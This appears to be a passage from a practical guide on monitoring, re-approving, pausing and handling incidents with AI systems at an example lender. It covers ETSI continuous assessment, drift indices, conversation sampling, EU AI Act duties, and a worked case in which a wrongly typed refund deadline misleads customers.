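| Dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Risk | Names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in summaries or logs |
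| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs, checked weekly and at every new release |
| Metric and limit | Share of outputs and log entries with detected personal data, at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | Software that recognises names, and a search for patterns such as phone numbers |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, so the system conforms |

"No personal data" in the fourth row becomes "at most one output in 200" in the fifth. The invented firm argues that a limit of zero would be impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is fair, but it also means the 0.3% could be all false alarms or all real leaks. If the lender's assistant had the same limit, it could disclose personal data in 100 conversations a month and still conform. A better rule for a serious harm would be to have a person check every detection and to allow no confirmed leaks.

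Before any automatic checking begins, stakeholders review and approve the measurement plan. This approval is separate from their later approval of the results. They review and approve the plan again only when the system, its data or the requirements change significantly, and ETSI does not define "significantly".

### Collecting evidence, judging it and acting on failure

Once the plan is approved, software runs it in a repeating cycle. A cycle can start on a scheduled date, after a new release, or in response to a warning sign such as a sudden drop in performance. The software gathers evidence from the live system, including logs, inputs and outputs, error rates, settings, change logs and incident reports. It calculates each metric, compares it with the limit and produces a report that links every result to a requirement and to the underlying data. People review the report, and if they order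 a correction, the next cycle shows whether it worked.

The same report can serve three purposes. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews it and records the system's status. In a third-party assessment, an outside body reads the results and reaches its own conclusion. A certification body can use the evidence to issue a certificate and then keep that certificate under review, perhaps through a direct data connection. ETSI calls this a "living certificate" because the body could renew or revoke it as new results arrive.

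When a system fails to stay within a limit, it loses its conforming status or has it adjusted, and the provider has to correct the fault. The second invented example is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. Each day, software compares recent data with the data used to train the model. On 7 August the difference is 0.27 on an index with a limit of 0.20, and it has been above the limit for three days. The report marks the model "non-conformant (temporary)" and sets a 15 August deadline for retraining it.

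The shop in this example could keep using the forecasts in the meantime. ETSI requires firms to document how they escalate problems, but lets them decide when a failing system must stop. An extra week of poor forecasts may leave a shop with too many umbrellas. For the lender, eight days would mean about 800 more recommended refusals from a model it already knew to be unreliable. The lender needs a rule, written beforehand, on what happens to applicants between the failed check and the repair.

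### What a faster check gains

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, makes the main argument for the method in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, which says that audits typically take place every six to twelve months and that risks can build up in between. The institute is not neutral, since it played a key role in the consortium behind the specification, according to its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

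The arithmetic still supports the institute. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day of the year, the next annual audit comes six months later on average. A fault that affects 0.5% of the assistant's conversations would mislead 600 customers in that time. A weekly check would come three or four days after the fault began, on average, when it had misled about 12. This assumes that the check can detect that kind of fault and that someone acts on the result.

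No study appears to have compared firms that use the ETSI method with firms that rely on periodic audits. Both examples in the specification are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

### Why the first assessment still matters

Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, accepts APRA's criticism but rejects some people's conclusion that continuous assurance makes one-off assurance obsolete. Monitoring software applies whatever metrics and limits somebody gave it. Brown calls it "a confident report writer with no warrant" until a qualified person has examined those choices on a particular day.

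A firm that uses one language model to check another needs evidence that the checking model works, and a third unchecked model cannot supply it. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem. At some point an independent person has to judge the evidence. The ETSI method includes this step in the approval of the measurement plan, so on Brown's reading the one-off assessment has moved from the AI system to the tools that monitor it.

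Brown runs BABL AI, which sells independent audits of AI systems, and the argument ends by recommending such audits, but its main point is still correct. The lender's loan model could pass every monthly accuracy check for years if the lender had defined accuracy as the share of approved borrowers who repay. That measure leaves out everyone the model wrongly refused, so running the check more often would not help.

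However, Brown overstates what the specification provides for. He wants the first assessment repeated on a regular schedule as well as after material changes, "exactly as TS 104 008 contemplates", but the text provides for a new approval only after significant changes. Brown's version is better because customers can change so gradually that no single month's change looks significant, and with a fixed date somebody would have to reconsider the limits anyway. He also reads the specification as making an outside auditor responsible for the measurement plan, but it lets the auditor either verify the plan or "formally accept" it, and an auditor could accept a plan without testing it.

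Brown also argues that a firm whose risk and audit staff lack the skills to carry out one credible assessment is unlikely to be able to design a system that carries out hundreds. In its review, APRA found that this lack of skills was common.

### Blind spots, ignored alerts and marking one's own work

Automatic checks cover only what somebody thought to measure. The support-ticket assistant conforms because little personal data appears in its output. But a customer might write that her husband has died and she cannot make this month's payment, and the assistant might summarise this as a question about payment dates. A member of staff relying on the summary would send a standard reply, and the check would count the summary as a success because it contains no personal data. An assistant that left out every personal detail would get a perfect score but produce less useful summaries.

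A firm can also leave out a risk deliberately. Under the specification, the assessment excludes any risk the firm accepts, and each system has a named owner with authority to accept risks. If a system keeps failing a check, its owner could therefore accept the risk and remove that failure from the next report. At the lender, the risk function should have to agree to any such acceptance, and the report should list accepted risks beside the results.

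The required dimensions cover the AI system but not human oversight. A lender that followed only the minimum list might check its loan model every day and never discover that its officers had stopped reading the files. The lender should add the officers' catch rate to the plan as a separate metric.

Alerts have the same weakness as approval prompts. If the lender runs 40 checks a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, its staff will receive about 104 false alarms a year. If four real faults also set off one alert each, only one alert in 27 matters. An analyst who has dismissed 50 harmless alerts may well dismiss the next one unread. Running fewer checks with better limits would help, as would recording who received each alert and what that person did, so that an auditor can find the alerts nobody opened.

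ETSI calls independence a fundamental requirement and tries to secure it through defined roles, objective measurements and openness about the results. In a self-assessment, though, the provider decides what to measure, sets the limits, runs the software, reviews the report and announces the outcome. The choice of what to measure may therefore be biased even if the measurements are objective. For example, a team whose model wrongly refuses 15% of good self-employed applicants could leave that group out of the assessment plan and still publish an accurate report of everything it measured.

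Outside certification reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The certification body is responsible for judging the evidence impartially, but the provider supplies that evidence and must ensure its integrity. If the provider's scanner misses a kind of leak, the certification body will miss it too, however often it receives new data. An outside assessor should therefore be able to pick live cases and test them with different tools. Inside the lender, the risk function could set the limits and internal audit could recalculate some results from the raw logs, so that the head of lending at least does neither job.

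### Why people still have to read cases

In its letter, APRA objects to relying on point-in-time and sample-based methods for models that change and degrade. It does not tell firms to replace human readers with software that checks everything. An internal auditor who reads 60 of the lender's 36,000 recommended refusals once a year is relying on a sample in this sense, and would probably miss a fault that began in the spring and affected one applicant in 200.

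The size of a sample and the age of its results are separate problems. If staff read 75 of the assistant's conversations every week, they read 3,900 a year, and the latest results are never more than a few days old. At six minutes per conversation, this takes seven and a half hours a week. Software often works from samples too, as in the support-ticket example.

A person needs to read the drafts because some failures are recognisable only to someone who understands the case. A program can check that an investment draft mentions the client's age, income and existing holdings. But an adviser would notice that the draft assumes another 15 years of salary when the client wrote about retiring early because of illness, even though every fact in the draft may be correct. Similarly, a reply to a customer in arrears can state the right date and amount but leave them wrongly believing that the lender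 has agreed to wait.

A language model can do some of this reading, and it can read every conversation. As with an automated marker in testing, the lender has to know how many failures the model misses, so staff should also read some of the conversations it passed.

Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations that the software had passed, and find three in which the assistant implied an agreement that did not exist. The best estimate is that 1% of passed conversations have this fault, or about 200 a month. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 40 to about 580 a month. The estimate is too imprecise to track small changes from month to month, and APRA would be right to object if the lender used it for that. But reading the sample has revealed a fault that no automatic check was designed to detect.

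The lender can now define an implied agreement, build a check for it, and test the check against the three conversations and others like them. The people who approved the measurement plan should also approve this addition. Staff should keep reading new conversations, because the new check will find only the kind of promise they have already seen.

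## Monitoring a live system and deciding when to approve it again

The example lender can total its assistant's refunds within the hour, but it needs a year or more to learn whether its loan model picked good borrowers. If it waited for the slow results, it could keep using a faulty system for months. The faster results can show that something has changed, but rarely whether anyone has been harmed. The lender needs both, and it must decide in advance how to respond to each result.

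### How soon each measure gives a result

| Measure | First useful result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs, such as missing fields, score bands and refund totals | Within hours | Whether the outputs were right |
| Conversations and files that staff read | Days to weeks | Rare errors, and errors that readers don't recognise |
| Complaints and appeals | Weeks to months | Customers who never learn of the error |
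| Seeded cases, at 25 a month | About four months | Errors unlike the seeded ones |
| Loan defaults | A year or more | Everyone the lender refused |

The fast measures are good at revealing breakdowns. If the connection to a credit agency fails overnight, the share of applications with missing fields will jump the next morning, before an officer has opened a file.

A default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A lender can therefore compare predicted defaults with actual ones only when that period ends. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of January's 7,000 borrowers will default, and 6% do. By the time the lender knows this, it has approved another 84,000 loans. If the same error affects them all, 840 more of those borrowers will default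 than the model predicted.

Missed first payments are an earlier but less reliable sign. Some borrowers miss the first payment only because the bank set up the direct debit wrongly.

### The missing outcomes of refused loans

Waiting longer does not help a lender check its refusals, because an applicant who never received a loan has no repayment outcome to compare with the prediction. These missing outcomes also affect the next version of the model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) explains that lenders train their models only on accepted applicants, which biases the sample.

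Scoring refused applicants again does not show whether they would have repaid. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals were not arbitrary. But nobody observed whether these businesses would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model mostly agrees with the earlier decisions. The result would be the same if the model and the earlier decisions were wrong about the same businesses.

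Refused applicants' other debts are better evidence. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) used credit reports to check whether refused mortgage applicants had fallen behind on any other kind of credit 24 months after applying. As a group, they had higher default rates than approved applicants. That supports the lender's judgement on average, but it does not identify which refused applicants would have kept up with mortgage payments.

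Statisticians call these methods reject inference. One of the simplest, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviews the studies that tried it and reports no significant improvement in any of them. Kozodoi got better results on one real data set with a method that assigns likely outcomes to refused applicants, but those outcomes are estimates.

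The most direct evidence would come from lending to some of the applicants the model would refuse. The lender could pick 30 a month at random from those just below the cut-off whose documents show that they can afford the repayments. At $8,000 each, these loans would total $240,000 a month. After a year the lender would have 360 of these borrowers, enough to estimate their repayment rate to within about five percentage points once the loans have run long enough. Lending law may limit such a trial, and the results would apply only to applicants near the cut-off. Refusals that officers overturn also lead to loans with known outcomes, but those borrowers are not a random sample because officers chose them for files that looked good.

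### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. To detect it before the defaults arrive, lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of applicants now with the mix when they built or approved the model:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the lender sorts applicants into three bands by predicted risk.

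| Predicted risk | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

A customary rule, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to a textbook by Lewis, is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. A dashboard with those limits would therefore show green, even though the top band has grown by half. A lender that refused everyone in that band would turn away 3,000 people a month instead of 2,000 and need ten careful reviewers instead of seven.

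The index can also understate a change in the assistant's work. If a recession triples the share of conversations about arrears from 2% to 6%, as in the earlier example, the PSI for arrears against everything else is only 0.046.

#### Why a borrowed threshold fails

The 0.1 limit doesn't reflect how much a change would harm the lender's applicants. It is also the same regardless of the number of applicants and bands, a criticism that du Pisanie and colleagues report from earlier work. With 10,000 applicants in three bands, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.0006 in only one month out of 20, so a value of 0.063 is clearly a real change. With 100 applicants in ten bands, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in roughly a third of months even if nothing had changed. A lender that used the 0.1 limit in both cases would ignore a real shift in its main business and keep investigating random variation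 at a small branch.

It is better to decide first what size of change matters, then calculate the PSI it would produce. If the lender wants to investigate when the high-risk band grows from 20% to 23% and the low-risk band shrinks to match, the corresponding PSI is 0.006, about a sixteenth of the customary limit.

The lender could also use a simpler measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review, the largest relative change in any band. In the example it is 50%. A manager can understand this measure without knowing logarithms, and the lender can choose a stricter limit where more is at stake. But small bands can easily exceed the limit, since a band that grows from 1% to 1.5% of applicants also scores 50%.

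The lender should compare each month with the approved baseline, whichever measure it uses. If the high-risk band grew by one percentage point a month for ten months, comparing each month with the previous one would never give a PSI above 0.001.

#### What a drift alarm means

A high PSI is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the model has become less accurate. What the data measures may have changed even if the people have not. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit provider that checks everyone's file for marketing purposes. A model that counts recent credit enquiries would then rate all those people as riskier, although their finances are the same.

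The PSI for the score can also miss a real change in the applicants when two changes cancel out. For instance, applicants' incomes and debts might both rise, leaving the average predicted risk the same. The lender should therefore calculate the PSI for each important characteristic as well as for the score. Even then, a rise in interest rates could cause more defaults among exactly the same mix of applicants, and comparing applications would not reveal it.

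### How many conversations to read

Somebody has to read what the assistant wrote to find its errors. If 0.5% of conversations contain a serious error, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains none is 0.995ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at about 598 conversations, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.995) ≈ 597.6.

Staff need four weeks to read that many conversations at 150 a week, which takes 15 hours each week. The assistant handles about 4,600 conversations a week, so it would make about 92 serious errors in that time. The lender should not plan on finding an error sooner, although it has an even chance of seeing its first one within a week, after 139 conversations.

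If readers notice only 70% of the errors, they need about 855 conversations, which takes nearly six weeks.

A first error does not prove that the assistant has got worse. An assistant that makes an error in 0.1% of conversations has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 600 conversations.

#### Looking where the errors are

Targeted sampling is faster. Suppose that 2,000 of the month's 20,000 conversations concern arrears or hardship and that 4% of them, 80 in total, contain a serious error. The other 18,000 contain 20 errors, so the overall rate is still 0.5%. If staff read only the arrears and hardship conversations, they need to read 74 for a 95% chance of seeing an error. That takes half a week, during which the assistant makes about 11 serious errors instead of 92.

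But the sample no longer represents all customers. Staff who read 150 of these conversations will find six errors on average, a rate of 4%. A manager who applied that rate to all 20,000 conversations would report 800 errors a month when there were 100. The lender has to calculate a rate for each group and weight it by the group's size.

Targeting also hides errors in the conversations it leaves out. If software selects conversations containing the word "arrears", it will miss the customer who writes, "I've got a bit behind since the baby came." It would also miss a new fault in answers about closing an account.

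The lender could sensibly split the 150 conversations it reads each week into 100 targeted ones and 50 chosen at random from the rest. At that pace, it would need about a year for a 95% chance of seeing one of the rarer errors among the other 18,000 conversations. If that is too slow, it can read more, or use software to search every conversation for faults that staff already recognise.

### Triggers for a new approval

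A re-approval trigger is a change or measurement, specified in advance, that requires a new approval decision for a live system. The lender should write its triggers into the original approval, before anyone is under pressure to keep a failing system running.

| Trigger | Example at the lender | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the assistant's language model | Full new approval |
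| Changed instructions or source documents | The period for disputing a fee falls from 90 days to 60 | Partial retest |
| New customer group | The lender begins to accept people with foreign credit histories | Full approval for that group |
| More authority to act | The assistant's refund limit rises from $20 to $50 | Full new approval |
| Crossed threshold | The high-risk band grows from 20% to 23% | Investigation, then a retest that fits the cause |
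| Incident | The assistant discloses another customer's data | Pause, then full new approval |
| Date | Twelve months have passed since the last full approval | Full new approval |

A log entry is enough for a change that cannot affect what a customer receives or what a reviewer sees, such as a new layout for the manager's dashboard. The entry should still give the reason for not testing.

A partial retest suits a change whose effects stay within a known area. After the change to the dispute period, testers would mostly test conversations about fees. They should also test a smaller set on other subjects, because new instructions to a language model can alter answers that nobody meant to change.

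A full new approval repeats the release process, including the trial with loan officers and the signed decision. It is necessary when the system is used for a new purpose or new customers, when it is given more power, or when nobody can tell which parts of it a change affects. The team can reuse earlier evidence about parts that the change does not affect. A partial retest on recent applications may be enough if the supplier has retrained a loan model on newer data of the same kind and the inputs and cut-off are unchanged.

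The team that wants a change has a reason to call it minor, so the risk function should confirm each classification, and internal audit should check a sample of the changes that were only logged. Both should also compare the current system with the version the lender approved, because small changes add up. Five increases of 10% raise a $20 refund limit to about $32.

Some changes happen outside the AI system. If the lender cuts its loan reviewers from ten to six, the model stays the same, but the reviewers may no longer have the 20 minutes per file that the approval assumed. A fall in the officers' catch rate should also trigger a new decision. A change to one system can also affect another that uses its output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where the supplier of a surgical risk model recalibrates it on newer patients. A separate ward system sets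 its alarm levels from those risk scores, so its warnings may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it.

The lender may not hear of a supplier's change in time, so it can ask the assistant the same 50 test questions every night and compare the answers with the previous ones. Wording will vary from night to night, but a sudden difference in many answers is a good reason to call the supplier.

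The right interval for the date trigger depends on the system. The OCC has told US community banks that its guidance does not require them to validate models every year. A year is still a reasonable maximum for the lender's loan model, because by then the lender can compare the model's predictions with the first defaults.

### What the EU's AI Act requires after release

#### Substantial modification

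Under EU law, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers re-approval. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify its intended purpose.

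After such a change, the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. For a credit model, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of when a system may need to be approved again. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn while in use, as long as the provider determined and assessed the changes beforehand.

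Ordinary updates are harder to classify. Schnurr imagines an employer that retrains its recruitment system on the past year's applications or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's settings, and a supplier that replaces the underlying language model. Each change could alter the risk to candidates, and whether it counts as substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. This gives providers a reason to define that assessment broadly. Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial, which would help. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the Commission's guidelines were still in preparation. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable and light rules.

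A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, as does one that turns a general chatbot into a credit-assessment tool. The lender should therefore ask the provider which range of cut-offs the assessment covered before it moves its loan cut-off from 430 to 450.

#### Systems already in use

Under the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a design change can also bring an older system under the Act. If a system for a listed use such as credit scoring was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

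If the lender's loan model was already in service, the Act's oversight duties might therefore not begin in December 2027. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation does not specify how large a design change must be to trigger them. The rule also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements to old models. The lender should not rely on this rule, since a needed redesign could bring the duties into force at short notice, and data protection law applies to its loan refusals either way.

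#### Post-market monitoring

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The provider must be able to use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies, and where relevant the analysis must cover the system's interaction with other AI systems. The provider must describe its method in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

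The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised template for that plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply. One reason the European Parliament and Council give is that providers will have the flexibility to fit their monitoring to their own organisation. However, a lender with several suppliers may receive plans that are difficult to compare.

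Deployers hold much of the useful data. A provider can see how often its model recommends refusal, but only the lender knows which refusals its officers overturned and why. The European Commission's published text of Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance meet this monitoring duty by following those rules. Article 72 similarly lets financial institutions that provide credit-scoring systems build the required monitoring plan into their existing monitoring, if it gives equivalent protection.

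None of this replaces the lender's own triggers, which also have to cover the assistant, the drafting tool and the officers' catch rate.

### Pausing and retiring a system

More people should be able to pause a system than to restart it. Besides the named person on each shift, the risk function should be able to order a pause, even if the head of lending objects. Only the people who approved the system should be able to authorize a restart, once they know what went wrong.

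Pausing the loan model needlessly for one working day delays about 500 applications. But the lender can usually recover from that delay, and an employee who gets into trouble over one false alarm will hesitate to pause the model again. An organisation can also pause only part of a system, for example by switching off refunds while the assistant goes on quoting opening hours.

Article 26 requires the lender to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The lender must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The exception for financial institutions mentions only the monitoring duty, so the lender should assume that the duties to suspend and inform still apply. It will need to help customers whom the system has already harmed separately.

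A pause should have a deadline, after which the lender repairs the system, restricts it or retires it. Retirement is the right choice when repeated corrections fail, when the supplier ends support, or when the lender can no longer get the data it needs to judge the system. It also makes sense when the necessary checking cancels the benefit, for example when checking each of the loan model's outputs takes as long as assessing the application by hand.

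When the lender retires a system, it should withdraw the system's access to customer data and make sure that no other software still uses its last scores. It also has to keep the records and remain able to explain old decisions. While loans that the model approved are still being repaid, the lender should keep comparing their defaults with the model's predictions, because the replacement may have the same faults that the old model learned from past lending data.

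## Responding when a system harms or misleads customers

Pausing a faulty system protects future customers, but it doesn't help those who have already received a wrong refusal or a false answer. Many of them don't know that anything went wrong. The lender needs a procedure for finding them and correcting the harm, and has to prepare most of it before the first incident.

### What counts as an AI incident

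IT departments usually open an incident when a server fails or a program returns an error, but an assistant can give a customer the wrong refund deadline without either happening.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could result in harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) cites these definitions and lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It defines a malfunction as a failure of a function to perform as intended, or of the system to meet the performance its provider has documented.

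An assistant that repeats a wrong document might not meet that description, since all of its software works as intended. The lender's own definition should therefore depend on what happened to the customer. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system's output, or an action based on it, gives a customer false information about money or rights, leads to a wrong decision about the customer, exposes their data or otherwise harms them. One confirmed case counts as an incident, even if nobody has proved a technical fault.

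An error that a loan officer catches in ordinary review belongs in the override log. An error becomes an incident if it reaches the applicant or if officers keep catching it.

### The procedure

| Step | Who decides | What the lender needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Any employee can open an incident | One place to report it, and examples of what counts |
| Rate severity | Duty manager; the risk function can raise the rating | A written scale |
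| Limit or stop the system | The named person on shift | A tested switch for each function |
| Start the fallback | Head of the team that uses the system | Trained staff, correct documents, a rehearsal |
| Preserve evidence | Risk function | The power to suspend deletion |
| Find everyone affected | Risk function, with a data analyst | Transcripts linked to customers and document versions |
| Correct and compensate | Complaints manager | Rules for redress, and a budget |
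| Report | Compliance officer | A list of authorities, deadlines and forms |
| Find the cause | Risk function | Access to change logs and staff |
| Restart | The people who approved the system | Test cases and conditions for restarting |

Some of these steps overlap. Reporting deadlines can start as soon as the lender learns of the problem, so the duty manager should call the compliance officer right after rating the severity.

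The rating depends on the worst plausible harm, the number of people the fault could have reached, whether the fault is still happening, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Few of these facts are certain in the first hour. It is safer to assume that everyone who could have received a wrong answer did, and to lower the rating later. If a duty manager waits for a second complaint, the fault continues.

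| Severity | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant shows a customer somebody else's data | Stop the system at once and call an executive |
| Serious | A false statement about money may have reached many customers | Switch off the affected function within the hour |
| Minor | The assistant gives the wrong opening hours for one branch | Correct the answer and log the incident |

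The team that runs the system should not be able to lower a rating without the risk function's agreement.

#### Limiting the system and rehearsing the fallback

Switching off one function is often better than switching off the whole system. If the lender stopped its assistant completely and staff spent 12 minutes on each conversation, the work would take 4,000 hours a month, or 40 people. If it sent only refund questions to staff, and these made up 4% of conversations, the work would take 160 hours, or two people. But the lender can do this only if it has already built a separate switch for refunds.

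A data disclosure is different. The lender should stop the whole assistant, because nobody yet knows which questions expose the data.

For the loan model, the first step is to hold any unsent refusal letters. Officers then begin the manual fallback, starting with the urgent applications.

An unrehearsed fallback may fail because staff lack access to the refund screen or have not assessed a loan without a score in two years. The lender should rehearse at least once a year, on a normal working day. To test the assistant's fallback, a manager orders its refund answers switched off and colleagues send in 50 invented questions. The team measures how long the assistant keeps answering after the order, how long customers wait for a person, and how many of the staff's answers are wrong. For the loan model, officers can assess 20 old applications by hand while somebody times them.

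The rehearsal should also check whether the fallback depends on whatever might have failed. If staff look up the refund rule in the same document the assistant uses, they will repeat any errors in it.

### A wrong refund rule for 14 days

Suppose the lender gives customers 60 days to dispute a fee. On a Monday morning, an employee reformats the document the assistant uses to answer refund questions and, while retyping a table, enters 30 days by mistake. The employee logs this as a formatting change, so nobody retests the assistant. The assistant starts telling customers whose fees are 31 to 60 days old that they are too late to dispute them. Most believe it, so they don't complain.

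An automatic check compares the assistant's replies with the refund policy, but it finds no errors because it uses the same faulty document as the assistant. The employees who read a weekly sample of conversations use that document too. Over the two weeks, about 240 of the assistant's 9,200 conversations (2.6%) contain the wrong deadline. The first week's random sample of 50 conversations has a 73% chance of including at least one of them, but a reader who checks it against the faulty document will pass it.

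At 10 am on the Monday two weeks after the change, a reader who used to handle refunds by phone sees "30 days", remembers the real rule and opens an incident. The duty manager has only one confirmed case but rates the incident as serious because the assistant takes every refund answer from the same document. By 10:20 the manager on shift has switched off refund answers and directed those customers to staff, who work from a separate copy of the rule.

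#### Saving the evidence before fixing the document

Before the employee who made the mistake corrects the document, the risk function should save the faulty version, the assistant's instructions, the model version, the change log and the transcripts. It should also suspend deletion, since the lender may normally delete routine conversations after a few weeks. The delay does not harm customers while refund answers are switched off.

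Without a copy of the faulty document, an investigator could see the wrong answers but might not be able to tell whether the document or the language model had caused the errors.

#### Finding the customers

The lender can use the change log to find when the fault began and the record of the switch to find when it ended. At 20,000 conversations a month, the assistant handled about 9,200 in those 14 days. If 4% concerned refunds, the lender must find about 368 customers, assuming each asked only once.

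Reading all 368 conversations at six minutes each takes 37 hours, so five people could do it in a day. Suppose they find that 240 customers received the wrong deadline. Account records show that 60 of them had a fee from 31 to 60 days old, so the assistant wrongly turned them away. The other 180 lost nothing directly, but they believe a false rule and may rely on it next time.

The labels that sort conversations by subject can miss refund questions such as "Why have you taken this twice?", so the lender should search all 9,200 transcripts for likely wordings of the wrong deadline. Staff can then read a random 300 of the 8,832 conversations not labelled as refunds. If none of the 300 contains the error, it is likely to appear in at most about 1% of the 8,832, or 88 conversations.

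This search depends on records that the lender kept before it knew it would need them.

| Missing record | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Document versions and change log | The lender has to search back to the last known correct answer. If that was three months ago, it must read 2,400 refund conversations, which takes 240 hours |
| Transcripts | It has to write to everyone who used the assistant in the two weeks, although 96% of them never asked about refunds |
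| Link between conversation and customer | It can only publish a notice and hope that the right people read it |
| Dates of fees | It cannot tell which customers lost money, so it has to ask them |

Some people will have used the assistant without logging in. The lender needs to post a notice for them on its website and in the assistant, and it should accept late claims from them without demanding a screenshot.

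#### Correcting the harm

The complaints manager, rather than the team that would pay, should decide what each group receives. The lender should treat claims from the 60 customers who were turned away as if they had made them on the day of the conversation. Otherwise many would miss the real 60-day deadline because of the lender's mistake. If the account record shows that the fee was refundable, the lender can simply refund it.

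The Civil Resolution Tribunal's award to Jake Moffatt shows how to calculate a loss. The tribunal's principle was to put a misled customer in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus interest from the date of Moffatt's first refund request. The example lender could likewise pay the refund with interest from the date of the conversation, plus any overdraft charge the customer incurred because the refund never arrived.

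The letter to the customer should say what the assistant got wrong, what the rule is, and what the lender has paid. It should also name someone to contact if the customer lost more than that. The other 180 customers need only a short correction.

If the assistant had instead mistakenly promised 90 days, the lender should honour that promise for anyone who waited because of it.

Wrong loan refusals are harder to correct. An officer who did not make the first decision should reconsider the application using the original documents, and the lender should correct any false information it sent to credit agencies. An applicant who still wants the loan can then have it. If the applicant borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the lender can calculate the loss, but a late approval does not repair the loss of a house.

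#### The cause and the restart

The fault began with a typing mistake and lasted 14 days because the lender's checks missed it. The employee could label the change as formatting without anyone confirming it. The automatic check and the human readers both relied on the faulty document. None of the nightly test questions covered the refund deadline. If one had, staff could have caught the error the next morning, after about 26 refund conversations instead of 368.

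A report that blames the employee would leave all of these weaknesses in place. It would be better to require a second person to approve any change to a number in the document, to compare replies with a separately held copy of the policy, and to add the missing test question.

The people who approved the assistant decide when refund answers may resume. The service manager should not make this decision alone, because a queue of customers gives that manager an obvious reason to restart early. In this case, a partial retest is probably enough, because the cause is known and limited to refunds. Staff could also read every refund conversation in the first week after the restart, which would take 18 hours for about 184 conversations.

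### Reporting duties and their deadlines

The wrong refund deadline probably does not trigger any of the three main EU reporting duties.

| Law | What a firm must report | Deadline | Wrong refund deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Usually 15 days | No, because the assistant is not a high-risk system |
| GDPR | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible | No, because nobody's data was lost, altered or exposed |
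| DORA | Major technology incidents at financial firms | Four hours after classification as major, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Probably not |

The lender should still record why it decided not to report, and check whether its financial supervisor has separate rules on harm to customers. It owes the 60 customers the same whether or not it has a duty to report.

#### Serious incidents under the AI Act

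A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities in the country where it occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across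 several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

A deployer such as the lender must inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the draft would pass the provider's duties to the deployer. The lender therefore needs a contact at the provider who answers at weekends.

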